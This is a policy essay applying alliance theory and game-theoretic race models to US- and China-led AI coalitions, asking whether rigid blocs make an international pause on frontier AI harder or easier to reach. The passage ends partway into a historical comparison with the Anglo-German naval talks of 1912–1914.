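# Alliance theory, rival AI blocs and the prospects for an agreement to pause AI development

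## Alliance theory: why states join blocs and what they fear inside them

Alliance theory is the branch of international relations that studies why states commit themselves to one another, which partners they choose, and what burdens the commitment later brings. Scholars developed most of it from the wars and arms races of the last two centuries, but it now has a new application in artificial intelligence (AI). In 2026 the United States gathered a coalition of states around AI called Pax Silica, and China gathered one called the World AI Cooperation Organization. Are these coalitions hardening into rival blocs, and would that make an international agreement to pause the most advanced AI work harder to reach?

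A pause agreement is an agreement between states to stop or cap the development of more capable AI, for a fixed period or until some condition holds. The work it would halt is called frontier AI, a term that covers the most capable models at a given time and the effort to build them. An alliance is a commitment between states, usually written, to support each other's security. A bloc is a group of states aligned with one leading power, with or without a promise of defense. Blocs differ in rigidity, which is how hard it is for a member to leave, to join the other side as well, or to make its own deals with the rival. The line between alliance and bloc is not sharp. Stephen Walt, whose theory comes first below, counts informal arrangements for security cooperation as alliances, so his findings apply to blocs more easily than the word "alliance" suggests.

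Much of the modern debate goes back to Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979). Waltz reasoned from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states to protect them, and polarity, the number of great powers. A bipolar system has two great powers and a multipolar system has three or more. He argued that under anarchy states must look after themselves, and that they tend to combine against any state strong enough to dominate them. Stephen Walt revised the account of whom they combine against. Glenn Snyder asked what allies fear from each other, and Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder asked when an alliance drags its members into war and when it fails to form in time.

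### Balance of threat

Statesmen have long feared that losing one country to a rival would lead to losing others. In 1947 Dean Acheson, then the second-ranking official in the US State Department, warned the cabinet that the loss of Greece to the Soviet Union would shake Turkey, Italy, France and the rest of Western Europe. The count-duke of Olivares, who ran Spain's foreign policy in 1635, reasoned similarly about Milan and Flanders. Both men assumed that third states join whoever is winning, which political scientists call bandwagoning. The opposite, joining with others against the dangerous state, is called balancing. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, cites both examples and explains why it matters which behavior prevails. If states balance, conquest does not benefit the conqueror, and a great power can leave distant quarrels alone. If they bandwagon, it may have to defend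 places of little value in themselves, because each loss leads to the next.

In *The Origins of Alliances*, Walt (1987) firmly supported the view that states balance, but he argued that they do so against the most threatening power, whereas Waltz had expected them to balance against the strongest. Walt identified four components of threat: a state's aggregate power (its total resources), its geographic proximity, its offensive capability, and how aggressive others perceive its intentions to be. Two equally strong states can therefore provoke very different reactions.

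If states balanced against power alone, the opposing coalitions in great wars should have been roughly equal, but figures in *Testing theories of alliance formation* (Walt, 1988) show that they were not. In the First World War, Britain, France and Russia controlled 27.9 percent of world industrial production, against 19.2 percent for Germany and Austria. After the United States entered the war and Russia left it, the share opposing Germany and Austria reached 51.7 percent. In the Second World War, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union outspent Germany on defense by roughly 4.5 to 1. In the Cold War, Western Europe allied with the stronger superpower, even though the United States produced about 40 percent of gross world product in 1950 and the Soviet Union 13.5 percent. A theory that states balance against threats explains these alignments. Germany was weaker than its enemies but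 behaved more dangerously, and the Soviet Union was close to the states it alarmed, while two oceans kept the United States at a distance.

Walt's main evidence is a survey of alliances in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979, which Slantchev (2001) summarizes in a review of *The Origins of Alliances*. The career of Gamal Abdel Nasser, Egypt's president, shows the pattern best. In 1955 Iraq joined the Baghdad Pact, a treaty network that included Britain, and tried to lead the Arab world. Syria and Saudi Arabia feared the Pact and sided with Egypt, and Nasser used nationalist feeling to intimidate Jordan into following. By the end of the Suez crisis of 1956 he dominated the region, but his neighbors now had more to fear from Egypt than from Iraq. In 1957 Saudi Arabia and Jordan therefore broke with him and formed a counter-alliance with Iraq. When Egypt and Syria merged into the United Arab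 Republic in 1958, Jordan and Iraq responded by forming a federation, and by 1962 Egypt was isolated. Egypt's bid for dominance ended only after its crushing defeat by Israel in 1967 and Nasser's death three years later. Arab states then formed their first effective alliance against Israel and fought the war of 1973.

Changes in Egypt's army or economy over two years can hardly explain the about-turn of 1957, so the episode favors threat over power as an explanation for alliances. Across the whole survey, Walt found that external threats were the most frequent cause of alliances and that balancing was far more common than bandwagoning. He also found that the superpowers chose regional partners to balance each other, while the regional states were largely indifferent to the global contest and allied against their neighbors. A small member of an AI coalition may likewise have joined to counter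 a neighbor, and care little about the balance between Washington and Beijing.

States did sometimes bandwagon, and Walt specified when to expect it. A weak state may bandwagon if it can add little to a defensive coalition but can still anger the threatening power. A state may also bandwagon if it has no allies within reach or thinks the outcome of a war is already certain. In each case, the state hopes the threatening power will moderate its aims.

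Bandwagoning should therefore appear in weak countries that border a great power, and Walt's 1988 study of Iran, Turkey, India and Pakistan examines one such case, Iran, closely. Soviet troops stayed in northern Iran after the Second World War, when British and American troops had left, and rebel republics held Azerbaijan and the Kurdish areas. Iran's prime minister, Ahmad Qavam, seemed at first to be giving way. He signed an oil agreement with Moscow, and in August 1946 he brought three members of the Tudeh, Iran's communist party, into the cabinet. But Qavam had made the oil agreement conditional on a complete Soviet withdrawal and a vote in parliament, which later rejected it. Meanwhile he and the Shah repeatedly asked the American ambassador what help they could count on, and the ambassador advised them to rely on the United Nations. In October the Shah nevertheless ordered the Tudeh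 out of the cabinet. Washington announced a sale of military equipment only afterwards, on October 28, and the Iranian government went on with its plans to retake Azerbaijan.

Walt infers that American credibility had little to do with Iran's decision to resist, which may be slightly too strong. He acknowledges that several historians give much of the credit to the ambassador's private urging, and the ambassador did press Qavam to move against the Tudeh six days before the Shah gave the order. Still, Iran acted on encouragement without a guarantee, which the domino theory would not have predicted.

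Walt also tested other explanations and found that shared ideology was a weaker motive than threat, and that some ideologies divided the states that held them. Pan-Arabism and international communism each called for a single movement under one leader, so governments that shared either ideology had reason to fear one another. Monarchies and liberal states made no such demand on each other. Foreign aid and political penetration did little by themselves to win allies.

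Most of the early critics pointed to politics inside the state. Schweller reviews them and thinks that Walt has answered them, though he does not support Walt's conclusion. Robert Kaufman argued that democracies balance late and badly. He said the 1930s should have been an easy case for the theory because Hitler had given ample warning, yet Britain and France appeased him. Walt replied that Hitler's intentions were ambiguous before the Munich agreement of 1938 and that the democracies responded vigorously after March 1939. Deborah Larson held that shaky regimes side with a strong neighbor to stay in office, but shaky regimes are weak states, which the theory already expects to bandwagon. Steven David described Third World leaders who appease a lesser enemy to deal with a deadlier one, often at home. The reply is that such a leader is still balancing against the greatest threat.

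If these replies allow almost any concession to a hostile power to count as balancing against some other danger, or as the natural act of a weak state, the theory becomes difficult to refute. Including perceived intentions adds to the difficulty, since an analyst may be tempted to treat a government's choice of ally as evidence of what it feared. Walt concedes that a balance of threats would be hard to measure, but answers that the balance of power is hard to measure too. That is fair, but it doesn't solve the problem for anyone who wants to use the theory to forecast.

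Schweller objects to how Walt set up the test. Walt examined only states that faced a significant external threat, and he defined bandwagoning as alignment with the source of the danger. Under those terms bandwagoning can only mean capitulation, and states seldom capitulate if they have a choice. In ordinary usage, people join a bandwagon willingly because they expect to benefit. Schweller argues that states balance to avoid losses but usually bandwagon to make gains, which they may do without facing a threat. Italy, for example, did not declare war on France in 1940 to protect itself from Germany, and Stalin entered the war against Japan in 1945 largely for the spoils. Walt himself had listed the spoils of victory among the motives for bandwagoning, but he chose cases in which that motive could hardly appear.

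There is still good evidence for a narrower claim, that states under serious threat mostly balance if they are strong enough to matter and can find allies. Walt's cases do not show that balancing predominates in world politics as a whole. This distinction matters for AI because a government may join a coalition to get chips and models without fearing any particular state.

### The alliance security dilemma

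A state still has worries after it joins a bloc. The "security dilemma" originally described relations between adversaries. As Jervis (1978) formulated it, policies that increase one state's security tend to decrease that of others. Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) applied the idea to relations between allies.

This alliance security dilemma comes from Glenn Snyder, though writers often credit it to Christensen and Jack Snyder. Their 1990 article, discussed below, refers readers to Glenn Snyder for the relevant concepts. Glenn Snyder attributes the two central terms, abandonment and entrapment, to Michael Mandelbaum's *The Nuclear Revolution* (1981).

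Snyder's model begins with several states of roughly equal strength and no alliances. None is aggressive, but none can be sure that the others aren't, and war would come too fast for any of them to find allies after it began. All of them might be better off if nobody allied, but each fears isolation, so they form rival camps that no one needed. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by not cooperating (here, by allying) whatever the others do, but all end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Snyder thinks the model captures alliance-making among the European powers between about 1870 and 1939. Before then, armies moved slowly enough to leave time for diplomacy after a war began.

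Once the camps exist, each member must also decide how firmly to back its ally. It faces two risks: abandonment, in which the ally leaves the alliance or withholds promised support, and entrapment, in which the ally drags it into a conflict where it has little or no interest of its own. A state that fears abandonment will show loyalty, but an ally sure of support may grow more reckless and so raise the risk of entrapment. A state that fears entrapment will keep its distance, but its ally may then start looking for other partners, which raises the risk of abandonment.

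The state also has to choose between firmness and conciliation toward its adversary. Firmness deters an expansionist opponent but provokes one that only wants to be safe. Conciliation calms an opponent that is content with the status quo but invites an expansionist one to push harder. In Snyder's account, if the opponent prefers the status quo, the two states are in a stag hunt, where both do best by cooperating and defect only out of mistrust. If the opponent is expansionist but would rather keep the peace than fight for its gains, they are in a version of chicken, where each hopes the other will back down. The state knows its own preferences but has to guess its opponent's, so it cannot tell which game it is in.

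The two choices interact, because ally and adversary both watch what the state does. Snyder's reasoning yields four combinations:

| | Firm toward the adversary | Conciliatory toward the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Support the ally | A consistent message that reassures the ally and deters an expansionist. It may embolden the ally and increase the adversary's hostility. | Reassures the ally and lowers tension if all goes well. The ally may suspect a deal behind its back, and the adversary may see weakness. |
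| Restrain the ally | Limits entrapment while still deterring, if all goes well. The ally may feel deserted, and the adversary may doubt the firmness. | A consistent message that lowers the risk of being dragged into war. The ally may turn away, and an expansionist may demand more. |

The easiest strategies to read correctly are the consistent ones, in which a state either supports its ally and stands firm against its adversary, or restrains its ally and conciliates its adversary. Snyder thinks that either may well keep the peace. With a mixed strategy, a state tries to achieve more, restraining the ally without alienating it and deterring the adversary without provoking it. It also risks a worse result than either consistent strategy would bring, because it relies on ambiguous messages that each audience has to interpret as intended, and messages meant for one audience reach the other. Nor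 can a state maximize its leverage over both ally and adversary, since its leverage over the ally is greatest when its commitment is weak and vague, and its leverage over the adversary is greatest when that commitment is firm and explicit.

If a great power proposed to its rival a pause in frontier AI development, that would be a conciliatory move in this sense. The great power would have to judge whether its rival wanted safety or advantage, and its partners would judge what the offer meant for them.

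Snyder holds that the dilemma is more severe in multipolar alliances than in bipolar ones. When great powers are roughly equal, each needs its partners to survive, and those partners have other great powers to turn to, so the threat of desertion is credible. It is much less credible in a bipolar system. The European members of NATO depended heavily on American protection and had no comparable protector to switch to. The United States did not depend on them as directly, but its strategic interest in containing the Soviet Union gave it reason to defend them however badly the allies got on. Snyder uses this to explain the persistent quarrels within NATO in the early 1980s. The allies could quarrel with little risk because nobody seriously expected the alliance to break up.

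A superpower in a bipolar system can therefore conciliate its rival more freely than a great power in a multipolar one. Sir Edward Grey, Britain's foreign secretary before 1914, saw that the tightening alliances were frightening Germany but did little about it because he feared losing France and Russia. The United States and the Soviet Union, by contrast, ran significant risks only with each other. Snyder offers this as an elaboration of Waltz's axiom that strategy can be flexible only when alignments are rigid, as they are in a bipolar system. In a multipolar system partners can leave, so a leader has to stick to a strategy that pleases them. The axiom contradicts the common intuition that hardened blocs leave less room for diplomacy.

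The evidence is weaker than the argument, especially for bipolar alliances. The multipolar side has a good deal of evidence, including the twenty-two episodes of bargaining between allies from 1879 to 1914 that Snyder (1997) examines in *Alliance politics*. The bipolar side of the 1984 article rests on NATO. Snyder says there that the claims fit NATO much better than the Warsaw Pact, and that bipolar alliances outside Europe behave somewhat differently. He also leaves out domestic politics for simplicity. These limits do not refute the argument, but they make it a weak basis for predictions about coalitions in Asia or the Gulf.

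### Chain-ganging and buck-passing

Waltz observed that multipolar systems go wrong in two opposite ways. Allies of similar strength may depend on each other so heavily that when one goes to war, the rest have to follow. Or each state may leave the burden of stopping a rising power to others. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, call the first failure chain-ganging and the second buck-passing. They also object that a theory that can account for any policy and its opposite explains neither.

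Christensen and Snyder's remedy is to add one variable from Jervis's work and apply it to alliances. The variable is the offense-defense balance, or whether attacking or defending is easier. Jervis had argued that the security dilemma eases when the defense has the advantage and when states can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. If leaders think attacking is easier, they fear that an ally might fall within weeks, before help could arrive, so they commit in advance and fight at full strength from the first day, whatever the quarrel was about. If they think defending is easier, it makes sense to wait, because the ally can probably hold out alone, the attacker will exhaust itself even if it wins, and their own forces will still be intact. Every state in the system can reason this way and decide to wait.

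Leaders act on their beliefs about whether attack or defense has the advantage, and those beliefs can be badly wrong. Before 1914 they overrated attack, and by the late 1930s they were overrating defense just as armored warfare was making conquest easier. The article suggests two sources for such errors. People generalize from the last major war, so the short wars before 1914 led them to expect attack to succeed, and the trench warfare that followed led them to expect it to fail. Armies that escape civilian control also tend to favor offensive plans, while civilians who want to stay out of a war have a motive to believe in defense.

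The argument uses the alliances of 1914 as its example of chain-ganging and the events of 1938 and 1939 as its example of buck-passing. France's conduct in those two later years is harder to explain. During the Munich crisis, Hitler needed most of his army for Czechoslovakia, which had thirty-four good divisions behind strong fortifications. France would have had a seven-to-one advantage in the west, against a German defensive line that was 5 percent complete, but it declined to fight. It went to war over Poland a year later, when Czechoslovakia was gone, the German line had grown from 517 bunkers to 11,283, and Germany had thirty-five divisions available in the west, up from eight.

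Christensen and Snyder attribute the reversal to a change in British policy. French leaders believed they would lose a long war alone but win a defensive one with Britain fully mobilized beside them. Britain offered no help in 1938. In 1939 it guaranteed Poland and began to enlarge its army, so France joined the guarantee to shift part of the burden of its own defense to Britain. Britain, meanwhile, was trying to contribute as little as it could, trusting in French fortifications and a long blockade.

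Leaders' beliefs about offense and defense may be a result of their alliance policy rather than its cause. Maurice Gamelin, the French chief of staff, told French politicians that an attack on the German line would be a bloody repetition of the Somme, but he told the British prime minister, whom he wanted to draw in, that a joint offensive would surely succeed. Christensen and Snyder grant that the wish to pass the buck partly produced such estimates. They reply that France could have spared itself more casualties by giving Poland no guarantee and hoping that Hitler would turn on the Soviet Union, and that it chose otherwise because it did believe a joint defense would hold. The reply has some force for France in 1939, but leaders may still often settle their alliance policy first and find the military theory later. Anyone who uses beliefs about technology to predict alliances has to take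 that possibility into account.

Schweller adds that the argument doesn't explain how states that wanted to change the existing order chose their side, such as Austria-Hungary and Turkey before the First World War, or Italy and Japan before the Second. The sample is also small and unusual, consisting of two crises on a continent where most neighbors were rivals. Christensen and Snyder themselves expect the logic to weaken where sea and air power matter more than land power. They also note that in the 1880s a general belief that defenses were strong seems to have kept the peace, because potential aggressors shared it. They think a multipolar world of well-armed nuclear states might resemble that decade.

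Following Waltz, Christensen and Snyder find no structural cause for either failure in a bipolar system. A superpower does not depend on small allies for its survival, so it need not follow a reckless one into war. Nor can it pass the buck, since no smaller state could stand up to the other superpower alone. Waltz also wrote that superpowers tend to overreact to trouble in distant places because nobody else will deal with it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that they can stay calm. Christensen and Snyder resolve the tension by arguing that the stakes on the periphery are small and that superpowers should therefore limit their commitments. They attribute Cold War leaders' failure to do so to faulty ideas and domestic politics. They call bipolarity "an ameliorator rather than a panacea," and the record does not support a much stronger claim.

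### How often allies entrap one another

Tongfi Kim (2011) and Michael Beckley (2015) both concluded that entrapment, in which a state is dragged into a war by its ally, is rare. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) summarizes Kim's reasoning that strong states can prevent entrapment and can refuse it if it threatens. On this view, they worry about entrapment more than abandonment mainly because they hardly worry about abandonment at all.

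If that is right, it weakens any argument that small partners could pull Washington or Beijing away from a pause against its will. But even if entrapment is rare, the fear of it would still affect what governments are willing to sign. States that fear entrapment write careful treaties, keep their promises vague and put pressure on reckless allies, and if these precautions work, entrapment will be rare because states feared it.

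The finding also fits strong allies better than weak ones. A weak ally cannot easily stop its protector from starting a conflict, and it suffers the consequences, often on its own territory. Kim gives the example of Japan in the late 1950s, which feared a war with the Soviet Union or China because it hosted American bases under a treaty that gave it little say in how the United States used them. Peh and colleagues argue that weak allies in a crisis fear entrapment and abandonment at once, and respond by trying to manage the conflict. Such allies consult the protector, quietly signal the limits of their support, recruit other countries to urge restraint, and offer the adversary inducements to talk. In the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, for instance, Australia, Canada and New Zealand pressed the United States to make the Chinese Nationalists withdraw from disputed offshore islands.

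Peh and colleagues trace these methods through South Korea's conduct in three crises between the United States and North Korea, in 1993–94, 2002–05 and 2017–18. The study can show how a weak ally behaves when it fears both dangers, but not how common that behavior is, because the researchers examined a single ally and chose periods in which it was already acting as a conflict manager. Even so, it shows that junior partners sometimes push their protectors toward restraint rather than toughness.

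Statistical work covers more cases but has difficulty separating cause from effect. In a University of Georgia dissertation, Leppo analyzed bilateral defense pacts signed since the Second World War and found that, contrary to expectation, deeper alliances were associated with a higher likelihood of conflict. Strong commitments may have emboldened allies, or states may have deepened their alliances because they expected a fight, and Leppo leaves both explanations open.

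A thesis by Huang bears on which is more likely. Huang measures how much backup a state has, meaning other defense partners who could step in if one failed, and gives deeper treaties more weight. When backup is one standard deviation higher, the yearly risk that a militarized dispute begins is roughly 23 percent higher. The effect appears only where at least one of the backup treaties is deep, and Huang attributes 88 percent of it to entrenched rivalries. So states seem to accumulate deep commitments where relations are already bad, and most of the extra danger comes with the rivalry. Emboldening may explain some of the other 12 percent, but this is weak support for the idea that alliances themselves drag states into conflict.

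### Two AI powers or several

Suppose two states are far ahead of all others in frontier AI. If Christensen and Jack Snyder are right about bipolarity, neither leader depends on its partners for survival, so neither has to let a nervous partner veto a pause. Nor can either rely on a third party to restrain its rival. If Glenn Snyder is right, a leader can make concessions to its rival without much fear that its partners will desert, especially when the blocs are rigid and the partners have nowhere else to go.

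Alliance theory predicts different behavior when three or more states lead in AI. Each would need the agreement of partners who could leave the alliance before it could offer restraint, and a partner with its own frontier program could defeat the pause by continuing that program. How the pause went wrong would depend on what governments believed about the technology. If they believed that a few months' lead in AI would let its holder overpower everyone else, they would see AI as favoring offense, which should bind allies together and lead them to race together. If they believed that latecomers could protect themselves well enough, each might welcome a pause but leave the others to enforce it.

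Balance-of-threat theory depends less on the number of leading powers. Walt found that states allied against the most dangerous power both in the multipolar world of the two world wars and in the bipolar one that followed, so third countries can be expected to choose a bloc based on whom they fear, whether AI has two leaders or five.

The hopeful expectations for a two-power world depend on each power being able to arm itself from its own resources, as the United States and the Soviet Union could. An AI power that has to buy its chips, or the machines that make them, from an ally cannot do this. It would have reason to fear abandonment even with a single rival, and its supplier, unlike an ordinary Cold War ally, would have a say in any pause.

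## How bloc ties could block a pause, or help one

A pause will last only if each leading power prefers it to racing and expects the other to keep to it. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the United States and China could meet both conditions for a pause on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly every cognitive task. They borrow two premises from people who want the United States to race for it. The first is that whichever state builds superintelligence first would gain a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The second is that states understand this and act rationally to protect their own survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either premise, but argue that anyone who accepts both should dread the race.

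A rival that saw such a weapon coming would have reason to attack the data centers and chip plants before the project succeeded. The racer could avoid an attack only if the rival failed to grasp the stakes, if the project stayed secret, or if the rival expected to win. But there is no reason to race a rival that does not grasp the stakes, a project of that size would be hard to hide, and a rival that expects to win must be so close that nobody has time for caution. If the racer succeeded anyway, it would have a system that could defeat any army, including its own, and the sudden leap in capability behind that advantage would leave little time to work out how to control the system. Even a system under control would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory might end democracy in the United States.

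A leader who accepts this reasoning faces what Katzke and Futerman call a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. A trust dilemma is another name for Glenn Snyder's stag hunt, in which each side likes mutual restraint best but would rather race than hold back alone. Joint restraint and a joint race are each stable once both sides expect them.

How much trust a pause requires depends on four payoffs. Let A be the value to one leader of a joint pause, B of racing alone, C of a joint race and D of pausing alone, and let p be the probability that the other side pauses. Pausing is then worth pA + (1 − p)D, and racing is worth pB + (1 − p)C. If A is greater than B, pausing pays when p exceeds

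(C − D) / [(C − D) + (A − B)]

*The Manhattan Trap*, on the reading that fits its text, gives payoffs of 10 for a joint pause, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for pausing alone. With these payoffs, pausing is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also pause is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman therefore think verification could be far from perfect and still support an agreement, especially as a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers that a rival could observe from outside. But nobody has measured these payoffs, and the threshold is so low because a joint pause is assumed to be worth five times as much as racing alone.

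### If leaders think they can win

A leader who expects to win the race and keep control of the result will value racing alone (B) much more highly. As B approaches the value of a joint pause (A), the level of trust needed to justify pausing rises toward 1. Once B reaches A, no amount of trust is enough, and the trust dilemma becomes a prisoner's dilemma again.

Katzke and Futerman give an example of how easily this can happen. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. A state that cares only about survival will go ahead. An agreement would reverse that choice only if it cut the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 percent and Washington believed that it had.

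There are some signs that leaders think in terms of winning. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote President Trump's "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But a slogan is poor evidence of what a government would do in a negotiation. They also point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports to China, which a government determined to race would be unlikely to do. They see no clear public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, but they warn that it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold.

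In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that each choose to pause or to race, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the two are nearly level and think losing control would do little harm compared with the value of winning, a race is the only stable outcome. If they think the harm would be great enough, both pause without needing to trust each other. The trust dilemma arises between these two cases. Under other conditions, the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. A smaller prize for the winner makes a pause possible under a wider range of conditions. Roussel and colleagues think the scope for a pause is limited at present but growing as more people take the loss of control seriously.

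Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, try to persuade leaders that winning is not worth it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.) They start from the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing assume, with payoffs of 3 for joint restraint and 4 for racing alone. They then lower the value of racing, because it makes catastrophe more likely and because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. This reduces the payoff for racing alone to 3, the same as for joint restraint. By the formula above, restraint still requires complete trust, so their case depends on two further claims, that cooperation brings benefits of its own and that a state which holds back makes its rival less likely to race. Both claims are plausible, but neither is certain enough to settle what a nervous government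 would do.

### How a bloc could narrow the room

All these models have two players and no allies. Allies can change both how much trust a leader needs before it will pause and how much trust it has.

Allies make a pause harder to agree if they fear abandonment. A partner that relies on its leader's models and protection may see a pause as a deal made without consulting it, and may respond by withholding minerals or bases, or by starting its own AI program. A leader that expects this loses something by pausing whether or not its rival also pauses. Snyder's argument about bipolar alliances suggests that the loss would be small, since the partners have no better ally to turn to. The nearest nuclear parallel is ambiguous. The Quincy Institute, a think tank, warns that US allies near Russia and China may choose to build their own nuclear arsenals rather than rely on American protection, but it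 treats this as a danger of unrestrained rivalry and recommends more cooperation between the great powers.

A bloc leader also has to convince its rival that it has stopped, which is harder if the rival counts the work of the leader's partners as the leader's own. The American AI Action Plan, as quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, calls it imperative that "the United States and its allies win this race." *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes further, proposing a US-led partnership of allied states and companies that would buy the next generation of chips and train a frontier model together. Beijing would almost certainly see Washington as involved in any training run inside such a partnership.

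The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) suggests how much pooling computing power could matter. A follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has halted, but only 4.4 months if it has as much compute as the leader. Deterring a follower with that much compute from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The model has two countries and no allies, but a follower that could use its partners' data centers would need closer to 4.4 months.

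Even when both leaders are sincere, every partner capable of frontier work has to comply for a pause to work. Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that catastrophically dangerous AI would threaten everyone wherever it came from, and Rendall and colleagues fear that the least cautious developer will decide the outcome for the rest. Partners also add sites to inspect. In Gan's example, two countries can sustain a pause for 18.9 months, but they can't sustain one at all if the cost of monitoring doubles.

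According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), developers build frontier models in only two jurisdictions, the United States and China, so the risk of a partner breaking a pause lies mostly in the future. Barnett notes that the number of AI chips in smaller countries is growing rapidly, and cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, so a partner that could not break a pause in the first year might be able to in the third.

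Bloc-building can also damage trust directly, because a rival may read it as a sign of hostile intent. Chinese officials have objected to American coalitions in these terms. In February 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson opposed the rules of "small circles" (China Daily, 2026), though the subject was an alliance on critical minerals. *China calls for open, inclusive AI development amid concerns over bloc confrontation* (Zhao, 2026) reports that in June another spokesperson, answering a question about AI and bloc confrontation, said that AI should not become a field of confrontation among major powers. China has a coalition of its own, so such remarks are partly positioning and show little about what Beijing privately fears. But even a little fear can be enough to damage trust. If Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that racing can persuade an opponent that it must race too, recruiting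 partners for a race could do the same.

Finally, rigid blocs leave few neutral states to mediate or inspect. A draft letter from the US State Department, described in Il Foglio's *Trump wants to impose a binary choice on AI* (2026), tells governments that they cannot belong to both the American and the Chinese coalition. Kazakhstan, which The Jerusalem Post reports has joined both, would have to choose. Katzke and Futerman, drawing on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argue that monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that it endangers the inspected state. Neutral inspectors may find that balance easier to strike than a rival's officers would.

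Still, the loss of neutrals is probably the least serious of these obstacles. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) allows the verifier to be either a government body or a third party. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), supports separate verification efforts by the United States and China.

### How a bloc could help

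A bloc leader that can make its partners comply removes much of the uncertainty they add. Bell (2023), for example, cites research showing that the United States coerced or persuaded West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan to give up their nuclear weapons programs. Rivals may even do this in parallel. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, argue that nuclear weapons could stay rare only if the superpowers colluded to coerce some states, and that they could manage this only if most others complied willingly. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, likewise models superpowers that use a mix of threats and bribes to make other states follow the rules.

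In AI, the obvious tool for policing partners is access to chips and models, but using it has a drawback. Experts in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) complain that Washington decides on access to advanced models "on the fly", which undermines its effort to export American AI while Chinese models are freely available. Competition for partners can also spread the technology that then has to be policed. The Watson Institute's *Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (2019) recounts how both superpowers shared nuclear technology with allies in the 1950s and soon afterwards had to cooperate in setting up an agency to safeguard it.

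Blocs also reduce the number of parties that must bargain. Barnett thinks a restraint regime could grow from an agreement between the United States and China, "with each bringing in their respective allies", and the draft treaty keeps the number of parties small so that the agreement can respond quickly. Barnett warns that this would become harder if AI development spread to more countries, or if more states were loosely aligned or unaligned. The loosely aligned states that might supply mediators are therefore also the ones that neither the United States nor China could bring along.

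### An illustration in numbers

An example with hypothetical numbers shows how these effects can combine. Suppose a leader values a joint pause at 4, racing alone at 3, a joint race at 2 and pausing alone at 0. By the formula above, pausing is the better choice if trust exceeds two-thirds. The leader thinks there is a 0.9 probability that its rival will comply, so it pauses.

If pausing angers the leader's own partners and so lowers its payoff from pausing by 0.5 whatever the rival does, the threshold rises from two-thirds to 0.83. The rival's 0.9 chance of complying is still enough. If instead the rival has five partners capable of frontier work, each with a 0.98 chance of complying, the chance that all six comply is 0.9 × 0.98⁵, or about 0.81, which is still above two-thirds. If both conditions hold, the leader races, because the 0.81 chance of full compliance is below the 0.83 threshold.

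| Situation | Trust needed | Trust available | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two leaders, no partners | 0.67 | 0.90 | Pause |
| Own partners impose a cost of 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.90 | Pause |
| Rival has five capable partners | 0.67 | 0.81 | Pause |
| Both complications | 0.83 | 0.81 | Race |
| Both, but the rival polices each partner to 0.998 | 0.83 | 0.89 | Pause |
| Both, but a joint pause is worth 6 | 0.50 | 0.81 | Pause |

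The last row represents leaders who come to see AI itself as a shared danger. Adding 2 to the joint pause gives the same result as subtracting 2 from every outcome in which somebody races. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, similarly finds that adding cumulative existential risks to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation.

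The margin between 0.81 and 0.83 is thin, and it depends on treating the six decisions as independent, which they probably would not be. If the partners did whatever their leader did, they would add no risk, trust would return to 0.9 and the pause would survive. If the rival complied in public but moved its forbidden work to a partner, trust could fall slightly further, to 0.80 at worst. The example also assumes that a breach by one small partner is as bad as one by the rival leader, that policing is free, and that nobody has time to detect cheating and respond.

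It also assumes that the leader knows its own payoffs, and the result is more sensitive to these than to the number of partners. Increasing the value of racing alone from 3 to 3.5 raises the threshold from 0.67 to 0.80, even without any alliance cost. Adding the alliance cost of 0.5 raises it to 1, at which point the leader would have no reason to prefer a pause even if the rival were certain to comply.

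## Britain, Germany and the failed naval pause of 1912–1914

Between 1912 and 1914, Britain and Germany discussed slowing or stopping battleship construction. Both had to consider their partners on the continent. Germany was allied with Austria-Hungary and Italy. France and Russia were allied with each other but not with Britain, which had settled its old disputes with both and usually took their side. This looser grouping was called the Triple Entente.

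The naval race grew out of German navy laws of 1898 and 1900. Their architect, Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, planned a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's and expected it to push Britain into accepting Germany as an equal world power (*Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, 1914-1918-online, 2015). Both sides measured the race in capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers), above all the powerful new dreadnoughts. Britain launched 29 capital ships between 1908 and 1912, and Germany launched 17 (Maurer, 2014). In the summer of 1911, Germany sent a warship to Agadir in Morocco to challenge France, and for a time British leaders feared a surprise attack on their fleet.

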